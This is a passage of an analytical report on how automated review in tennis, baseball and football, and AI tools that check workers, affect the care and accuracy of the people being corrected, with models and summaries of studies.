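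where H is the cost per call of running the system. Mistaken in calls contribute a saving only if putting one right costs less than about 72% of the loss from letting it stand, because review first has to make up for the extra ones that officials now make. For mistaken out calls the limit is about 248%, since officials make fewer of them to begin with. A tournament can offset a loss on one kind against a saving on the other.

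Whether review is worthwhile also depends on the price of the system. During the study years, Hawk-Eye cost $40,000 to $50,000 per court per week. With 25 matches per court per week, 25 balls per match within 100 mm of a line, and no cost to corrections, review would pay for itself only if each uncorrected mistake did at least $1,316 to $1,645 of harm. PlayReplay, a newer system, costs one American tennis centre about $3,200 per court per year. At 200 matches a year, the threshold falls to about $13 per mistake, or $45 if correcting a mistake costs as much as leaving it uncorrected. The $13 and $45 figures assume that officials at a local tennis centre would respond to review as professional officials did, which nobody has tested.

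Part of the benefit of review comes from officials changing their calls. On the same counts, if officials had kept making mistakes at their old rates, and review had corrected the same share of each kind, it would have removed 3.68 mistakes per 100 calls. With the changed calls, there were 4.86 fewer uncorrected mistakes per 100 calls than without review. If both kinds of mistake are equally harmful and corrections cost nothing, a tournament could justify spending 32% more on review than if officials had not changed their calls. This calculation uses the raw difference in initial mistakes, 1.42 per 100 calls, which is somewhat larger than the adjusted estimate of 1.1 and just as uncertain.

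The change in officials' calls after Hawk-Eye review began left about 0.39 more mistaken "in" calls and 1.57 fewer mistaken "out" calls standing per 100 calls. This change makes review less valuable to a tournament if a mistaken "in" call does more than about four times as much harm as a mistaken "out" call. If correcting a mistake does as much harm as letting it stand, the threshold is about 3.4 times.

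## Evidence from baseball and football

Baseball has much fuller records than tennis. Cameras have tracked pitches at every Major League Baseball park since 2008, and the data include the umpire's name, unlike the tennis data. But when the league let players challenge calls in 2026, it also changed the definition of a strike, so umpires who called pitches differently that season may have been responding to either change.

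When a batter doesn't swing at a pitch, the home-plate umpire calls it a strike if it touched the strike zone and a ball if it missed. Three strikes put the batter out, and four balls let the batter walk to first base. A *mistaken strike* is a strike call on a pitch that missed the zone, and a *mistaken ball* is a ball call on a pitch that touched it. Mistaken strikes hurt the batter, and mistaken balls hurt the pitcher and the catcher, who crouches in front of the umpire to receive the pitch.

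### Two challenges a team

Only those three players can challenge. As the league explains in *Everything you need to know about the new ABS Challenge System* (2026), they have about two seconds to tap their cap or helmet, and the umpire refuses the request if a teammate or the bench helped them decide. An animation on the stadium's video board then shows whether the pitch touched the zone. Each team starts with two challenges and loses one only when the umpire was right. A team with none left at the start of an extra inning gets one more.

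When a ball or strike call is overturned in baseball, the umpire changes the call and the count, so there are no disputes like those in tennis over whether to replay a point. Complications arise mainly when runners were moving. If a runner steals third base on a pitch called ball four, and review changes the call to strike three, the batter is out but the runner stays at third because the wrong call didn't affect the catcher's throw. In trials in 2025, a challenge took 13.8 seconds on average.

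The automated zone is a flat rectangle above the middle of home plate. It is 17 inches wide, like the plate, and runs from 27% to 53.5% of the batter's height. A pitch that touches any part of it is a strike. *Automated Balls and Strikes*, from the umpire statistics site UmpScorecards, notes that the system seems to allow no margin of error.

The number of challenges each team is allowed affects how many mistakes review can correct. In minor-league trials, games averaged 5.8 challenges when each team was allowed three and 3.9 when each was allowed two. In the 2026 regular season, players made 10,557 challenges, or 4.35 a game, and won 5,686 of them, according to KSL's *Robot umpires flip 54% of challenged calls in ABS debut*.

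### Some mistakes are safer than others

Players challenged ball calls more often than strike calls, and with more success. The Los Angeles Times' *Dodgers, Angels receive surprising report cards* (2026) reports 5,792 challenges by the fielding side and 4,765 by batters. Catchers won 59% of theirs and batters 49%, a gap the newspaper attributes to the catcher's steady view from behind the plate.

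These success rates leave out mistakes that nobody challenged, so they don't measure how often mistakes were corrected. Lee and colleagues come closer to measuring that by looking at calls that review would certainly have reversed. When a team still had a challenge and the call was wrong by one to three inches, the fielding side challenged 31% to 65% of pitches wrongly called balls, depending on the distance, while batters challenged only 19% to 30% of pitches wrongly called strikes. In tennis, review similarly corrected a larger share of mistaken "in" calls than of mistaken "out" calls.

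Players miss so many chances partly because they can't locate pitches as precisely as the cameras can. Lee and colleagues predicted whether each challenge would succeed in two ways, once from the exact position of the pitch and once from information available to the players. Challenge rates varied by about 21 percentage points with the prediction based on the players' information, but by only about 6 points with the one based on exact position. Having one challenge left instead of two made little difference.

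The pressure on an umpire also depends on who is playing. KSL reports that Tampa Bay's Yandy Díaz batted 686 times in 2026 without challenging a call. None of his teammates could challenge a strike called against him, so an umpire who knew his habits could wrongly call a strike with little fear of reversal. Philadelphia catcher J.T. Realmuto won 81% of his challenges, the best rate among catchers who made at least 75.

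The game situation also affects how readily players challenge. *Challenge or Pass?* (2026), a study of when teams should challenge, compares two first-inning calls. One was a first-pitch strike with nobody on base. The other was a third strike on a full count (three balls and two strikes) with two runners on, where a ball would have loaded the bases. Players take more chances on calls like the second. Up to mid-June, they won 59% of challenges on the first pitch to a batter but only 38% on a full count, according to Baseball Reference's *2026 MLB Automated Ball-Strike (ABS) Challenge Analysis*, so most full-count challenges publicly confirmed the umpire's call. Players also won fewer challenges late in the game, when an unused challenge will soon be of no use. Teams with both challenges left won 60% of their challenges in the first inning and 36% in the ninth.

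### When one team runs out

The contrast in challenge pressure is greatest when one team has lost both its challenges, because review can then correct only the mistakes that hurt the other team. The model of the overruling penalty c predicts that umpires who mind being corrected will respond to this imbalance in the opposite way from umpires who don't.

The table shows error rates for pitches inside the zone (mistaken balls) and outside it (mistaken strikes). The rates are for an umpire who gets 80% of close pitches right without review, given even odds that a pitch is in the zone and an attention cost κ of about 0.72. Where players can still challenge, review corrects 45% of mistaken balls and 25% of mistaken strikes, both within the ranges that Lee and colleagues found for clear misses.

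| Who can still challenge | Mistaken balls, c = 0 | Mistaken strikes, c = 0 | Mistaken balls, c = −2 | Mistaken strikes, c = −2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither team | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Both teams | 48% | 15% | 11% | 17% |
| Fielding side only | 61% | 7% | 9% | 26% |
| Batting side only | 14% | 35% | 24% | 12% |

If only the batting team can challenge, only mistaken strikes can be overturned. An umpire with c = −2 then becomes more reluctant to call strikes, to avoid an embarrassing reversal, while an umpire with c = 0 calls more of them because mistaken strikes may be corrected. How an umpire's calls change when a team runs out of challenges would therefore show whether c is above or below −1. The new definition of the strike zone couldn't explain such a change, because the zone stays the same throughout a game.

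The model probably exaggerates these differences, as it did in the experiments on rewards. A comparison using real games would also need care, because a team usually runs out of challenges late in the game, and only after the umpire has been right twice. Umpires who were seeing the ball well that evening would therefore be over-represented.

### Where umpires drew the edge

For now, the most detailed evidence on umpires under review comes from the rest of Lee and colleagues' study. They collected 4,114,256 ball and strike calls by 141 umpires from 2015 to 24 August 2026. The 2026 season up to that date included 8,447 challenges, and 53.6% of them succeeded. Where a challenge had reversed a call, the researchers restored the umpire's initial call. They also recalculated where earlier pitches crossed the middle of the plate, because the published data gave their position at the front.

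They then measured every season against the same rectangle, the 2026 automated zone, and concentrated on 842,456 pitches within three inches of one edge and well away from the corners. If d is how many inches inside the edge a pitch passed, their basic model is

probability of a strike call = 1 / (1 + e^(−(d + α) / σ))

Here α is how far outside the edge the umpire's own boundary lies. As with line calls, a higher σ means a flatter curve and may be a sign of less attention. An umpire whose boundary is in the right place gets 77% of pitches right at one inch from the edge if σ is 0.82 inches, and 73% if σ is 1 inch.

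Umpires were already changing before 2026, so Lee and colleagues forecast that season by extending a straight line fitted to the eleven earlier ones. The actual boundary was further in than forecast, both for the zone as a whole and at the bottom, inside and outside edges. It moved most at the bottom and the outside, where umpires had been most generous to pitchers. The top edge and σ on all four edges stayed within their forecast ranges.

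The next table compares error rates near the edges in 2026 with the average for 2015–2025, by type of pitch.

| Pitch | Mistaken strikes, 2015–2025 | Mistaken strikes, 2026 | Mistaken balls, 2015–2025 | Mistaken balls, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-seam fastball | 41.9% | 25.0% | 15.3% | 15.4% |
| Sinker | 43.7% | 25.6% | 14.7% | 14.5% |
| Cutter | 44.1% | 26.8% | 15.5% | 14.8% |
| Slider | 45.1% | 27.8% | 14.9% | 15.1% |
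| Curveball | 43.5% | 29.2% | 14.3% | 15.5% |
| Changeup | 40.8% | 20.2% | 13.3% | 18.1% |

Umpires made far fewer mistaken strike calls on every type of pitch, and each drop exceeded the earlier trend. They made about as many mistaken ball calls as before, except on changeups.

For fastballs, the rates imply that sensitivity rose from about 1.2 to 1.7 and that the criterion moved from −0.4 to −0.2, closer to neutral. Review can't be credited with all of this, because the average goes back to 2015 and σ had been falling for years. The comparison with the trend supports attributing only the change in where umpires drew the boundary to review.

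This study can in principle detect lower effort, because it measures σ separately from the boundary and adjusts for differences between umpires. But all the umpires came under review together, so the only comparison is with the forecast. With eleven seasons of data, σ would have to miss the forecast by about 2.7 times its usual yearly scatter to fall outside the 95% range. If that scatter were 0.03 inches, umpires could lose about two percentage points of accuracy on pitches an inch from the edge without the study detecting it. The evidence is therefore against a large safety-net effect but doesn't rule out a small one.

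### A new zone at the same time

Under the old rule the strike zone was a three-dimensional box, but in practice umpires called a rounded area that favoured pitchers. According to the league's figures, the highest point of that area was at 55.6% of the batter's height and the lowest at 24.2%. For a batter six feet tall, the top of the automated zone is an inch and a half lower and the bottom is two inches higher. The players' union told its members much the same in its *ABS Challenge Strike Zone Comparison*, and added that the effect would vary with height.

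An umpire who accepted the new definition would call fewer low strikes, whether or not anyone could challenge the calls. UmpScorecards, which grades umpires, now defines a strike by the automated zone but still grades earlier seasons by its old method. Comparing its accuracy figures for 2025 and 2026 therefore mixes a change in how umpires call pitches with a change in grading method.

In 2022, two years before it automated its calls, Korea's baseball league told umpires to call a wider strike zone. That instruction alone led umpires to move their boundary outwards in a single winter, with no machine to overrule them. *Who Gains When the Umpire Is a Machine?* (Cho and Lee, 2026) compares each season's calls with the later automated rule. Between 2021 and 2022, the share of pitches inside the automated zone that umpires called balls fell from 18.6% to 13.7%, while the share of pitches outside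 it that they called strikes rose only from 5.9% to 6.2%.

Lee and colleagues try to address the problem in the American data by including in their analysis the gap between each batter's official edge and the fixed rectangle they use. This works if umpires responded to the new league-wide definition as they had to differences between batters. That assumption can't be checked, because the new definition and the challenges began at the same time.

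The official strike zone was as wide as the plate both before and after 2026, yet umpires pulled in the zone they called on both sides. The new definition can explain part of this change, because a curving pitch could clip the front or back corner of the old box and still miss the new flat rectangle. It is less clear that the definition explains all of it. Umpires may have started to call the width that the rule had always specified, either because they were learning from the machine where the edge was or because they expected challenges.

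But a wish to avoid reversals doesn't fit the direction of the change very well. Players challenge clear mistakes more often when the pitch was called a ball than when it was called a strike, so an umpire who dreaded both kinds of reversal equally would lean towards calling strikes. Umpires instead moved towards calling balls. Under the model, umpires who didn't mind being corrected would also move that way, but they would make many more mistakes, and the umpires' actual accuracy didn't suffer. Learning the new zone is a simpler explanation than either, unless umpires particularly hate being overruled by a batter.

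The change may also have begun early. FanSided reports that umpires were already calling fewer borderline strikes in 2025, before the first regular-season challenge. If they were preparing for review, the 2025 season moves the forecast towards the automated zone and understates the effect of review. If they had some other reason, it may also explain part of the change in 2026.

### After a reversal

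The definition of the strike zone does not change during a game, so changes in an umpire's calls after a reversal should be easier to interpret. For each edge of the zone, Lee and colleagues compared the change in calls after a successful challenge with the change after an unsuccessful one. The sample contained 59,076 pitches, about eight per edge per game.

After review turned a ball into a strike, umpires moved that edge outwards (p = 0.014). After review turned a strike into a ball, they seemed to move it inwards, but the evidence was weak (p = 0.145). The other three edges showed no significant movement. Neither adjustment was detectable by the start of the umpire's next game, though the estimates were too imprecise to rule out a small one. There was no consistent change in σ, and so no sign that umpires looked harder or gave up after being corrected.

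Part of this pattern could appear even if umpires ignored the reversals, because the study counts the reversed call itself in the earlier period. Suppose an umpire would normally call a strike on 70% of pitches like the one that review changed from a ball to a strike, and on 30% of pitches like one where review upheld the ball call. The reversed call leaves the earlier period 0.7 strikes below the expected number, while the upheld call leaves it only 0.3 below. If the earlier period has four pitches at that edge, the difference of 0.4 makes the umpire whose call was reversed look 10 percentage points stricter beforehand, and so more generous afterwards. This is equivalent to about a third of an inch. The effect would appear only at the reviewed edge and only in the same game, as does the pattern the researchers found. Leaving the challenged pitches out of the earlier period would be a useful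 check.

Umpires can also learn of their mistakes without a successful challenge. According to OutKick's *How Have MLB Umpires Performed In The ABS Era So Far?*, they wear earpieces and can ask the system's operator about any pitch, challenged or not. An umpire who does this throughout a game could learn the new zone without having a call overturned.

### Watched but not overruled

Long before challenges, the league used cameras to monitor its umpires, which gives them a different incentive. If monitoring catches a mistake after the game, the umpire suffers but the wrong call still stands. Let μ be the share of mistakes that monitoring catches, and let c again be the loss from being caught. The stake is then

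stake under monitoring = 1 − μc

compared with 1 − η(1 + c) under correction. With c at −0.5 and 40% of mistakes caught, monitoring raises the stake from 1 to 1.2, while correction lowers it to 0.8. The gap of 0.4 is the comfort of knowing that the right call will prevail. Monitoring on its own should never make an umpire less careful.

An early study is consistent with this. According to the University of Texas at Austin (2007), the economist Daniel Hamermesh and colleagues examined every major-league pitch from 2004 to 2006 and found that umpires were more likely to call strikes for pitchers of their own race or ethnicity. The favouritism was weaker in ballparks with electronic monitoring, in front of larger crowds, and when one more call could end the batter's turn. This is only weak evidence that umpires made more effort in those conditions, because favouritism would also fall if they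 looked no harder but stopped giving some pitchers the benefit of the doubt.

John Charles Bradbury examined effort more directly in a 2019 study of QuesTec, an early camera system for monitoring umpires. As Lee and colleagues summarise it, Bradbury found some evidence that umpires shirked less, but he put more weight on their willingness to follow the league's directives.

The best evidence that umpires adjust their effort is that they are more accurate when a call matters more to the result of the game. Archsmith, Heyes and colleagues (2021), in *The Dynamics of Inattention in the (Baseball) Field*, studied more than three million calls by 127 umpires between 2008 and 2018. They measured how much each call could affect the result, which baseball analysts call its *leverage*, and adjusted for the speed, type, position and movement of the pitch. When leverage was one standard deviation higher,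 the chance of a correct call rose by 0.61%, enough to lift an average umpire to the 73rd percentile.

Attention given to one call also seems to leave less for others. High leverage earlier in the same half-inning reduced the chance of a correct call by 0.32% per standard deviation, and a half-inning that was likely to become tense later reduced it by 0.49%. The effect of earlier leverage disappeared after the short break between half-innings. Archsmith and colleagues conclude that umpires have a limited stock of attention and save some of it for the calls that matter most.

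This study can detect lower effort if more accurate calls on equally difficult pitches mean closer attention. A changed threshold can also raise accuracy, so this inference isn't certain. But the pattern of saving and recovery is hard to explain by thresholds alone. It suggests that effort can slightly improve judgments of pitches, unlike judgments of angles in the laboratory.

Limited attention also complicates the safety-net effect. If review makes some calls matter less to an umpire, the umpire may shift attention to other pitches in the same half-inning, and total errors might hardly change. Comparing calls at high and low leverage before and after 2026 would help distinguish reliance on review from fear of reversal. If players save their challenges for important moments, umpires who rely on review should lose some of their extra accuracy at those moments, while umpires who fear reversal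 should gain more. The new definition of the zone applies to both kinds of moment, so it should interfere less with this comparison than with one between whole seasons.

By 2026, cameras had fully monitored every umpire for years, and the league used the data to evaluate them. Adding challenges therefore changed less than it did in tennis, where officials' grades did not at first depend on the cameras. Baseball umpires' careers already depended on the camera data, so they may have had little freedom to reduce their effort.

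### When the machine makes every call

In Korean baseball, an automated system has called every ball and strike since 2024. The umpire hears the calls through an earpiece, and players can't challenge them. Cho and Lee compare calls before and after the change, using more than a million pitches from 2021 to 2026. Before automation, umpires were 6.1 percentage points more likely to call a strike on a borderline pitch when the batter was well ahead in the count, and 6.7 points less likely when the batter had two strikes. Both tendencies disappeared with automation.

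American umpires have similar habits, which persisted even though their calls were occasionally overruled. Lee and colleagues found that the whole called strike zone shrank in 2026 but remained widest with three balls and no strikes and narrowest with no balls and two strikes. Rational inattention may partly justify this pattern. If pitchers aim for the middle of the zone when the count is three balls and no strikes, an umpire who is unsure where the ball went should lean towards calling a strike. Reluctance to end the batter's turn would produce the same pattern.

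Correction also reduced, but did not eliminate, the value of *framing*, the catcher's skill at receiving a borderline pitch so that it looks like a strike. TSN (2026) reported early in the season that the 30 best framers were saving 0.565 runs per 100 innings, down from 0.704 the year before. In Korea, differences in framing between catchers had been consistent from one sample of pitches to another, but under automation they became indistinguishable from chance.

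Favouritism towards stars changed in a similar way. American umpires had given batters with several All-Star selections a smaller strike zone than other batters, and Lee and colleagues found that the difference narrowed in 2026. Korean umpires had also called slightly fewer borderline strikes on star batters before an automated system began calling balls and strikes. Cho and Lee estimate that this favouritism was worth only about one run per star batter per season.

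The Korean results cannot show whether umpires put in less effort, because the data since 2024 contain no human judgements. Umpires who have spent years repeating calls from an earpiece may well have lost some of their skill, but testing this would require having them call pitches without it.

### Football's video referees

In football, a human video assistant checks the referee's decision on replays if it concerns a goal, a penalty, a straight red card or the identity of the player punished. The assistant is meant to step in only for a clear mistake or a serious missed incident, and the referee usually makes the final decision after looking at a screen. Being overruled by a colleague, or invited to reverse one's own decision, may feel quite different from being overruled by a machine.

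Much of the research is about whether video review reduces referees' bias towards the home team. In their survey of this work, Lee and colleagues describe partial reductions. Whether a study counts the referee's first decision or the one that stood after review matters a great deal for what it can show about effort.

Suppose, with invented figures, that referees wrongly award ten penalties to home teams and six to away teams over a season, and that video review cancels half of each. The final count is five to three, so the home advantage has shrunk from four penalties to two, although the referees have not changed. If they had become more careless and wrongly awarded twelve and eight, the final count would be six to four, which is the same reduction. One would expect review that catches some mistakes to reduce bias partially, so a partial reduction is not evidence of how closely referees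 watch the play.

To detect lower effort, a study would need the referee's initial decisions from before and after video review began, including fouls the referee did not call. It would also need an independent panel to judge them all by the same standard. Judging consistently is much harder here than in tennis or baseball, because experts watching the same replay often disagree about a foul.

Offside is closer to a line call, because it depends mainly on where the players were. But the review procedure itself changed how assistant referees make the initial decision. In many close cases, they now keep the flag down until the attack has finished, because a review could not restart an attack stopped by a wrong flag. An increase in late flags, or in goals given at first and then disallowed on review, may therefore show only that assistants are following instructions.

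## Experiments on being judged and being backed up

Hawk-Eye review exposes an official's mistake, reverses it and sometimes forces a decision on whether to replay the point, all at once. Almog and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell whether officials would have reacted the same way to human reviewers. Experiments can vary one element at a time, but researchers have run them mostly with online workers, who have no crowd watching.

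### A machine's grade and a person's

In *When an AI Judges Your Work*, Almog, Lippman and Martin (2026) test whether people work differently when AI rather than a person judges them. They asked 208 people in the United States to write captions for 20 photographs, and told a random half that ChatGPT would grade the captions and the other half that a person would. A caption earned a $1 bonus if it ranked in the top 30% for its photograph within its group, so nobody gained from having a lenient judge. Afterwards, ChatGPT and three graduate students graded every caption.

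| Average per caption | Expecting a human judge | Expecting ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Length in characters | 229 | 251 |
| Writing time | 94 seconds | 85 seconds |
| Share containing pasted text | 10.4% | 20.1% |
| ChatGPT's grade, out of 9 | 6.32 | 6.05 |
| Graduate students' grade, out of 9 | 4.97 | 5.07 |

People who expected ChatGPT wrote more in less time. They saved time by pasting text, presumably often from a chatbot, and the time difference disappears after controlling for pasting.

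Whether they also wrote worse captions depends on how one treats length. The students rated their captions 0.10 points higher, but the students also gave about one extra point for every 100 characters, so the extra 22 characters alone should have added 0.22 points. At equal length, both kinds of grader preferred the captions written for a human judge, by 12% to 20% of a standard deviation. But the expected judge also affected length, and a reader who likes detail might reasonably count length as part of quality.

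Chance could explain a good part of the doubling in pasting. Just 26 people, who pasted text into nearly all their captions, account for about three-quarters of all the pasting. The gap between the groups is roughly 200 captions, which is the whole output of ten people, so an uneven split of these heavy pasters between the groups could have produced much of it.

There is some evidence that people care less about a machine's verdict than a human's. Workers rated how happy a high score made them, apart from the money, on a five-point scale. Those judged by a human averaged 4.41, and those judged by ChatGPT averaged 4.09. If criticism from a machine also hurts less, the overruling penalty c would be lower under automated correction than under human review. But the question was about praise, and the workers received their grades in private. Players, colleagues and spectators see Hawk-Eye's verdict,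 and the official may mind their opinion rather than the machine's verdict itself.

According to Almog, Lippman and Martin, Brice Corgnet and colleagues similarly found that replacing human co-workers with algorithms changed performance by reducing social pressure.

### When an employer can see the corrections

In *Barriers to AI Adoption*, Almog (2025) varied who could see that an AI system had corrected a worker. He hired 450 freelancers on the job site Upwork to identify blurred pictures, and analysed the work of 449. For each of 50 pictures, the worker first chose one of 16 categories, such as bear or bicycle. The worker then saw the AI system's answer, which was right 85% of the time, and could switch to it if the two differed. A hiring specialist scored the workers, who had a chance of a second job at double the $10 pay.

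For 150 randomly chosen workers, the specialist saw only how many of their final answers were right. For the other 299, the specialist also saw how often they had switched to the AI's answer. All the workers knew what the specialist would see, and knew that the specialist had been told to judge only how accurate each worker would be at the same task with the same help.

| Outcome | Switches hidden | Change when visible | Standard error |
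|---|---|---|---|
| Time on the first answer | 21.3 seconds | +2.1 seconds | 1.1 |
| First answers right | 55.3% | +0.8 points | 1.2 |
| Answers switched to the AI's | 30.5% | −4.3 points | 1.4 |
| Final answers right | 79.1% | −2.7 points | 0.8 |

Workers accepted fewer corrections when the specialist could see them, and their final answers got worse. Almog simulated the first group refusing a random 14% of the corrections they had accepted, and accuracy fell by almost the same amount, so workers were not choosing more carefully which advice to refuse.

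Their fear of a penalty was realistic, at least judging by how they scored one another. Some of the rehired workers scored profiles of other workers, and their pay depended on how accurate those workers would be in the second job. Each percentage point of final accuracy raised a profile's score by about one point, and each percentage point of switching lowered it by 0.36. A mistake that the machine corrected was therefore worth 0.64 of an answer that was right the first time, so c was about −0.36. This is well short of −1, where the model predicts that review leaves effort unchanged.

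With c at −0.36, making switches visible should still have made first answers matter more. When switches were hidden, the AI's help corrected about 53% of wrong first answers, leaving aside the occasional switch from right to wrong. If hidden corrections carried no penalty for the worker, the stake on the first answer was about 0.47. When switches were visible, workers corrected only about 46% of their mistakes and were penalized for doing so, which raised the stake to about 0.70. Although the stake rose by about half, workers spent only about two more seconds on each picture, and their first answers hardly improved. Trying harder may make little difference with blurred pictures, as with the angles in earlier laboratory tests.

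These workers could avoid embarrassment by refusing the correction, which tennis officials can't do. Publicity might therefore do more damage in a workplace where people can refuse a machine's correction than in tennis.

In a companion experiment, *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025), people used the same kind of AI help less when others could see them using it, which lowered their chances of a bonus. Nobody else's opinion affected their pay, so hiring prospects are not the whole explanation. The effect was stronger among participants from ethnic minorities than among white participants, which suggests that a single value of c for a whole workforce may hide large differences.

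*Measuring the Welfare Effects of Shame and Pride* (Butera, Metcalfe and colleagues, 2022) puts a monetary value on public recognition in experiments on exercise and charitable work. Recognition motivated people in every experiment, but high performers enjoyed it and low performers suffered from it. A separate *Replication Report* reproduces the results of the part in which people did a task requiring effort.

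The model of the overruling penalty contains only the shame. To add the pride, let u be the share of right calls that players challenge and v the pleasure of having the screen confirm one. The stake becomes

stake = 1 + uv − η(1 + c)

If players challenge 5% of right calls and v is 0.5, pride adds 0.025 to the stake. With a correction rate η of 0.4, an equally strong dislike of being caught (c = −0.5) adds 0.2. Pride matters less here because most right calls are never reviewed. It would matter more for an official whose right calls players often challenged.

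### Who slackens when nobody checks

An average can also hide opposite responses. In *Monitoring, Motivation and Management*, Nagin, Rebitzer and colleagues (2002) varied the rate at which a company monitored its employees during ordinary work. According to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Rational Cheaters vs. Intrinsic Motivators*, the experiment involved 768 telemarketers, who phoned possible donors to ask for contributions.

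A significant fraction of the employees behaved as "rational cheaters", shirking more when they were less likely to be caught. Many others did not respond to the monitoring rate at all. In its summary of the experiment, the Innovation Growth Lab reports a 78% difference between the two groups' responses, measured by the ratio of bad calls to good ones. Employees who took advantage of weaker monitoring tended to think the employer was unfair or uncaring.

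It would be natural to expect the first group to slacken under automated correction and the second to carry on as before. The model predicts the reverse. So far it has given every official the same value, 1, for a right result. Let that value be w instead, so that

stake = w − η(w + c)

With no checks, a conscientious worker who cares only about the result (w = 1 and c = 0) has a stake of 1, and a cheater who cares only about getting caught (w = 0 and c = −1) has a stake of 0. If a machine then corrects 40% of mistakes and exposes the worker each time, the stakes become 0.6 and 0.4. The conscientious worker takes less care because the machine fixes some mistakes, while the cheater starts to take some care because the machine exposes them.

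This assumes that conscientious people care about the final result. Someone who takes pride in getting it right unaided would not relax. The call-centre experiment could not distinguish these two kinds of people because the company varied monitoring but not correction. With a mixture of such people, a workforce's average accuracy could stay the same while many individuals changed a great deal. This could have happened in tennis without being visible in the data. Baseball's data include the umpire's name, so they could show whether some umpires became more careful in 2026 and others less.

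Monitoring can also reduce how much people care. Almog, Lippman and Martin cite an experiment by David Dickinson and Marie-Claire Villeval in which monitoring beyond a certain level lowered effort. In the formula, w would fall as checks became more intrusive. This result qualifies the simpler model's prediction that monitoring without correction never makes anyone less careful.

### Less effort with advice

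The clearest measurements of effort come from experiments in which the machine gives its advice first. These experiments are only indirect evidence about correction, because the advice changes what people believe before they start looking.

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, paid people to judge whether statements drawn from Wikipedia were true. Participants could search the web, and earned 35 cents for each right answer plus a chance of winning $20 that grew with their accuracy. In the second of two stages, they judged 40 statements each under five arrangements in random order, which gave 80,000 judgements in all. In one arrangement they saw an AI system's estimate of the chance that each statement was true, and in another they worked alone.

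| Per statement | Without the AI's estimate | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Time taken | 48.3 seconds | 44.6 seconds |
| Said they used outside sources | 69.4% | 63.0% |
| Clicked the search link provided | 41.8% | 37.2% |
| Right answers | 68.9% | 72.3% |

On average, people worked a little less and got more right, but they cut their effort more when the advice was confident. In the first stage, where 1,501 people always saw the AI's estimate, they spent about 40% less time when the AI rated a statement as certainly true than when it gave the statement a 50% chance of being true.

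Rational inattention would predict this even among diligent people, since someone who is nearly sure has little left to learn. These participants would have done better to look even less, because when the AI was confident, they got fewer answers right than if they had copied it. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this lower accuracy mainly to people's overconfidence in what they had found out themselves.

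Effort can fall further in more skilled work. For *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 résumés each and gave some of the recruiters, chosen at random, recommendations from an algorithm. Agarwal and colleagues report that more precise recommendations cut the recruiters' effort by nearly 40%, and that overall accuracy was higher with a less precise system. In Dell'Acqua's model, this can happen because a better algorithm gives people less reason to stay attentive, and the loss of their effort can outweigh the better advice.

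### Checking after the work

Penda Health, a chain of clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya, uses a tool that comes closer to automated correction. The tool, AI Consult, has a language model read the patient's record whenever the clinician finishes a section, such as the diagnosis or the prescriptions. A green mark means that the model found no problem, a yellow mark comes with comments, and a red alert interrupts the clinician. The clinician must acknowledge a red alert before continuing, but still makes every decision.

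Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without an AI decision-support tool. Independent doctors who read the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors when clinicians had the tool. The records reflect the clinicians' decisions after they had seen any alerts, so these figures don't show how good their first attempts were.

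Another measure does cover clinicians' first attempts. In the group with the tool, the share of visits in which the clinician's initial entries triggered a red alert fell from 45% to 35% over the course of the study. If clinicians had been relying on the tool to catch their mistakes, this share should have risen. Korom and colleagues conclude that clinicians were learning to avoid the alerts.

That counts against a large safety-net effect, but two things weaken this evidence. Penda was still adjusting the tool in the early weeks, and had found in testing that it gave too many red alerts for missing parts of a patient's history. Clinicians could also avoid some alerts by filling in a form more completely, without making better diagnoses. For instance, missing vital signs triggered a red alert.

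In a later randomised trial of the tool, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues assigned 52 clinical officers to work with it and 51 to work without it. Clinical officers have three years of training and provide much of Kenya's primary care. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinician had the tool and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher.

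The median consultation lasted 11 minutes in both groups. Clinicians with the tool also kept better records, and in a sample of 2,000 visits, the odds that experts would rate the diagnosis as appropriate were 1.74 times as high with the tool as without it. There is therefore no sign that clinicians hurried because the tool was checking their work. But they must have spent some of those 11 minutes reading and answering alerts, so they may have spent slightly less time on their own first judgement. The trial compared finished records, and a direct test would have needed the first drafts from both groups.

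Clinicians also ignored many of the corrections. Experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and considered 92% of the advice safe and appropriate, or mostly so. Clinicians followed it completely in 20% of cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The tool therefore corrected between 20% and 77% of the problems it flagged, depending on how partial changes are counted, and it may have missed others. This limited how much clinicians could safely relax, even if they didn't mind being corrected.

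Penda's designers first ran the check when the patient was about to move on to the pharmacy or the laboratory. By then the clinician had often explained the plan and found it uncomfortable to take it back in front of the patient. The designers moved the check earlier, so that clinicians, unlike tennis officials, usually received a correction before anyone else had heard the mistake.

### When the checker depends on the work

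AI Consult also differs from Hawk-Eye in that its accuracy depends on the effort of the person being checked. It can only assess what the clinician has written down, so a careless record also weakens the check, whereas Hawk-Eye's reading is the same however closely the line judge was watching.

Appeals courts resemble the clinic in this respect. Feess and Sarel (2018), in *Judicial Effort and the Appeals System*, model trial judges who want to decide correctly and who lose reputation when a higher court reverses them. The possibility of appeal makes these judges work harder if their effort greatly improves the higher court's accuracy. A careful judge presumably benefits because a well-prepared case makes it easier for the higher court to recognise a sound decision and uphold it.

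There is also good evidence that judges react when other people reverse their decisions. Norwegian courts assign appeals to panels at random, and some panels are more likely than others to change a sentence. Bhuller and Sigstad (2025), in *Feedback and Learning*, use these differences to compare judges who were reversed partly by chance with judges who were not. A reversal changed how likely the judge was to send later defendants to prison.

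This design avoids a weakness of the tennis comparisons, where the reversals were not random. It also shows that people can respond to being overruled even when no machine is involved. But it concerns how severely judges sentence, which is closer to an official's threshold than to how much attention the official pays.

### How large a penalty?

The experiments differ in who learns of a correction and whether the person being corrected can refuse it, so their values of c are probably at different distances from the turning point at c = −1.

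| Setting | Who learns of the correction | Can the person refuse it? | Likely value of c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upwork, switches hidden | Only the worker | Yes | Close to 0 |
| Kenyan clinics | Mainly the clinician | Yes | Small |
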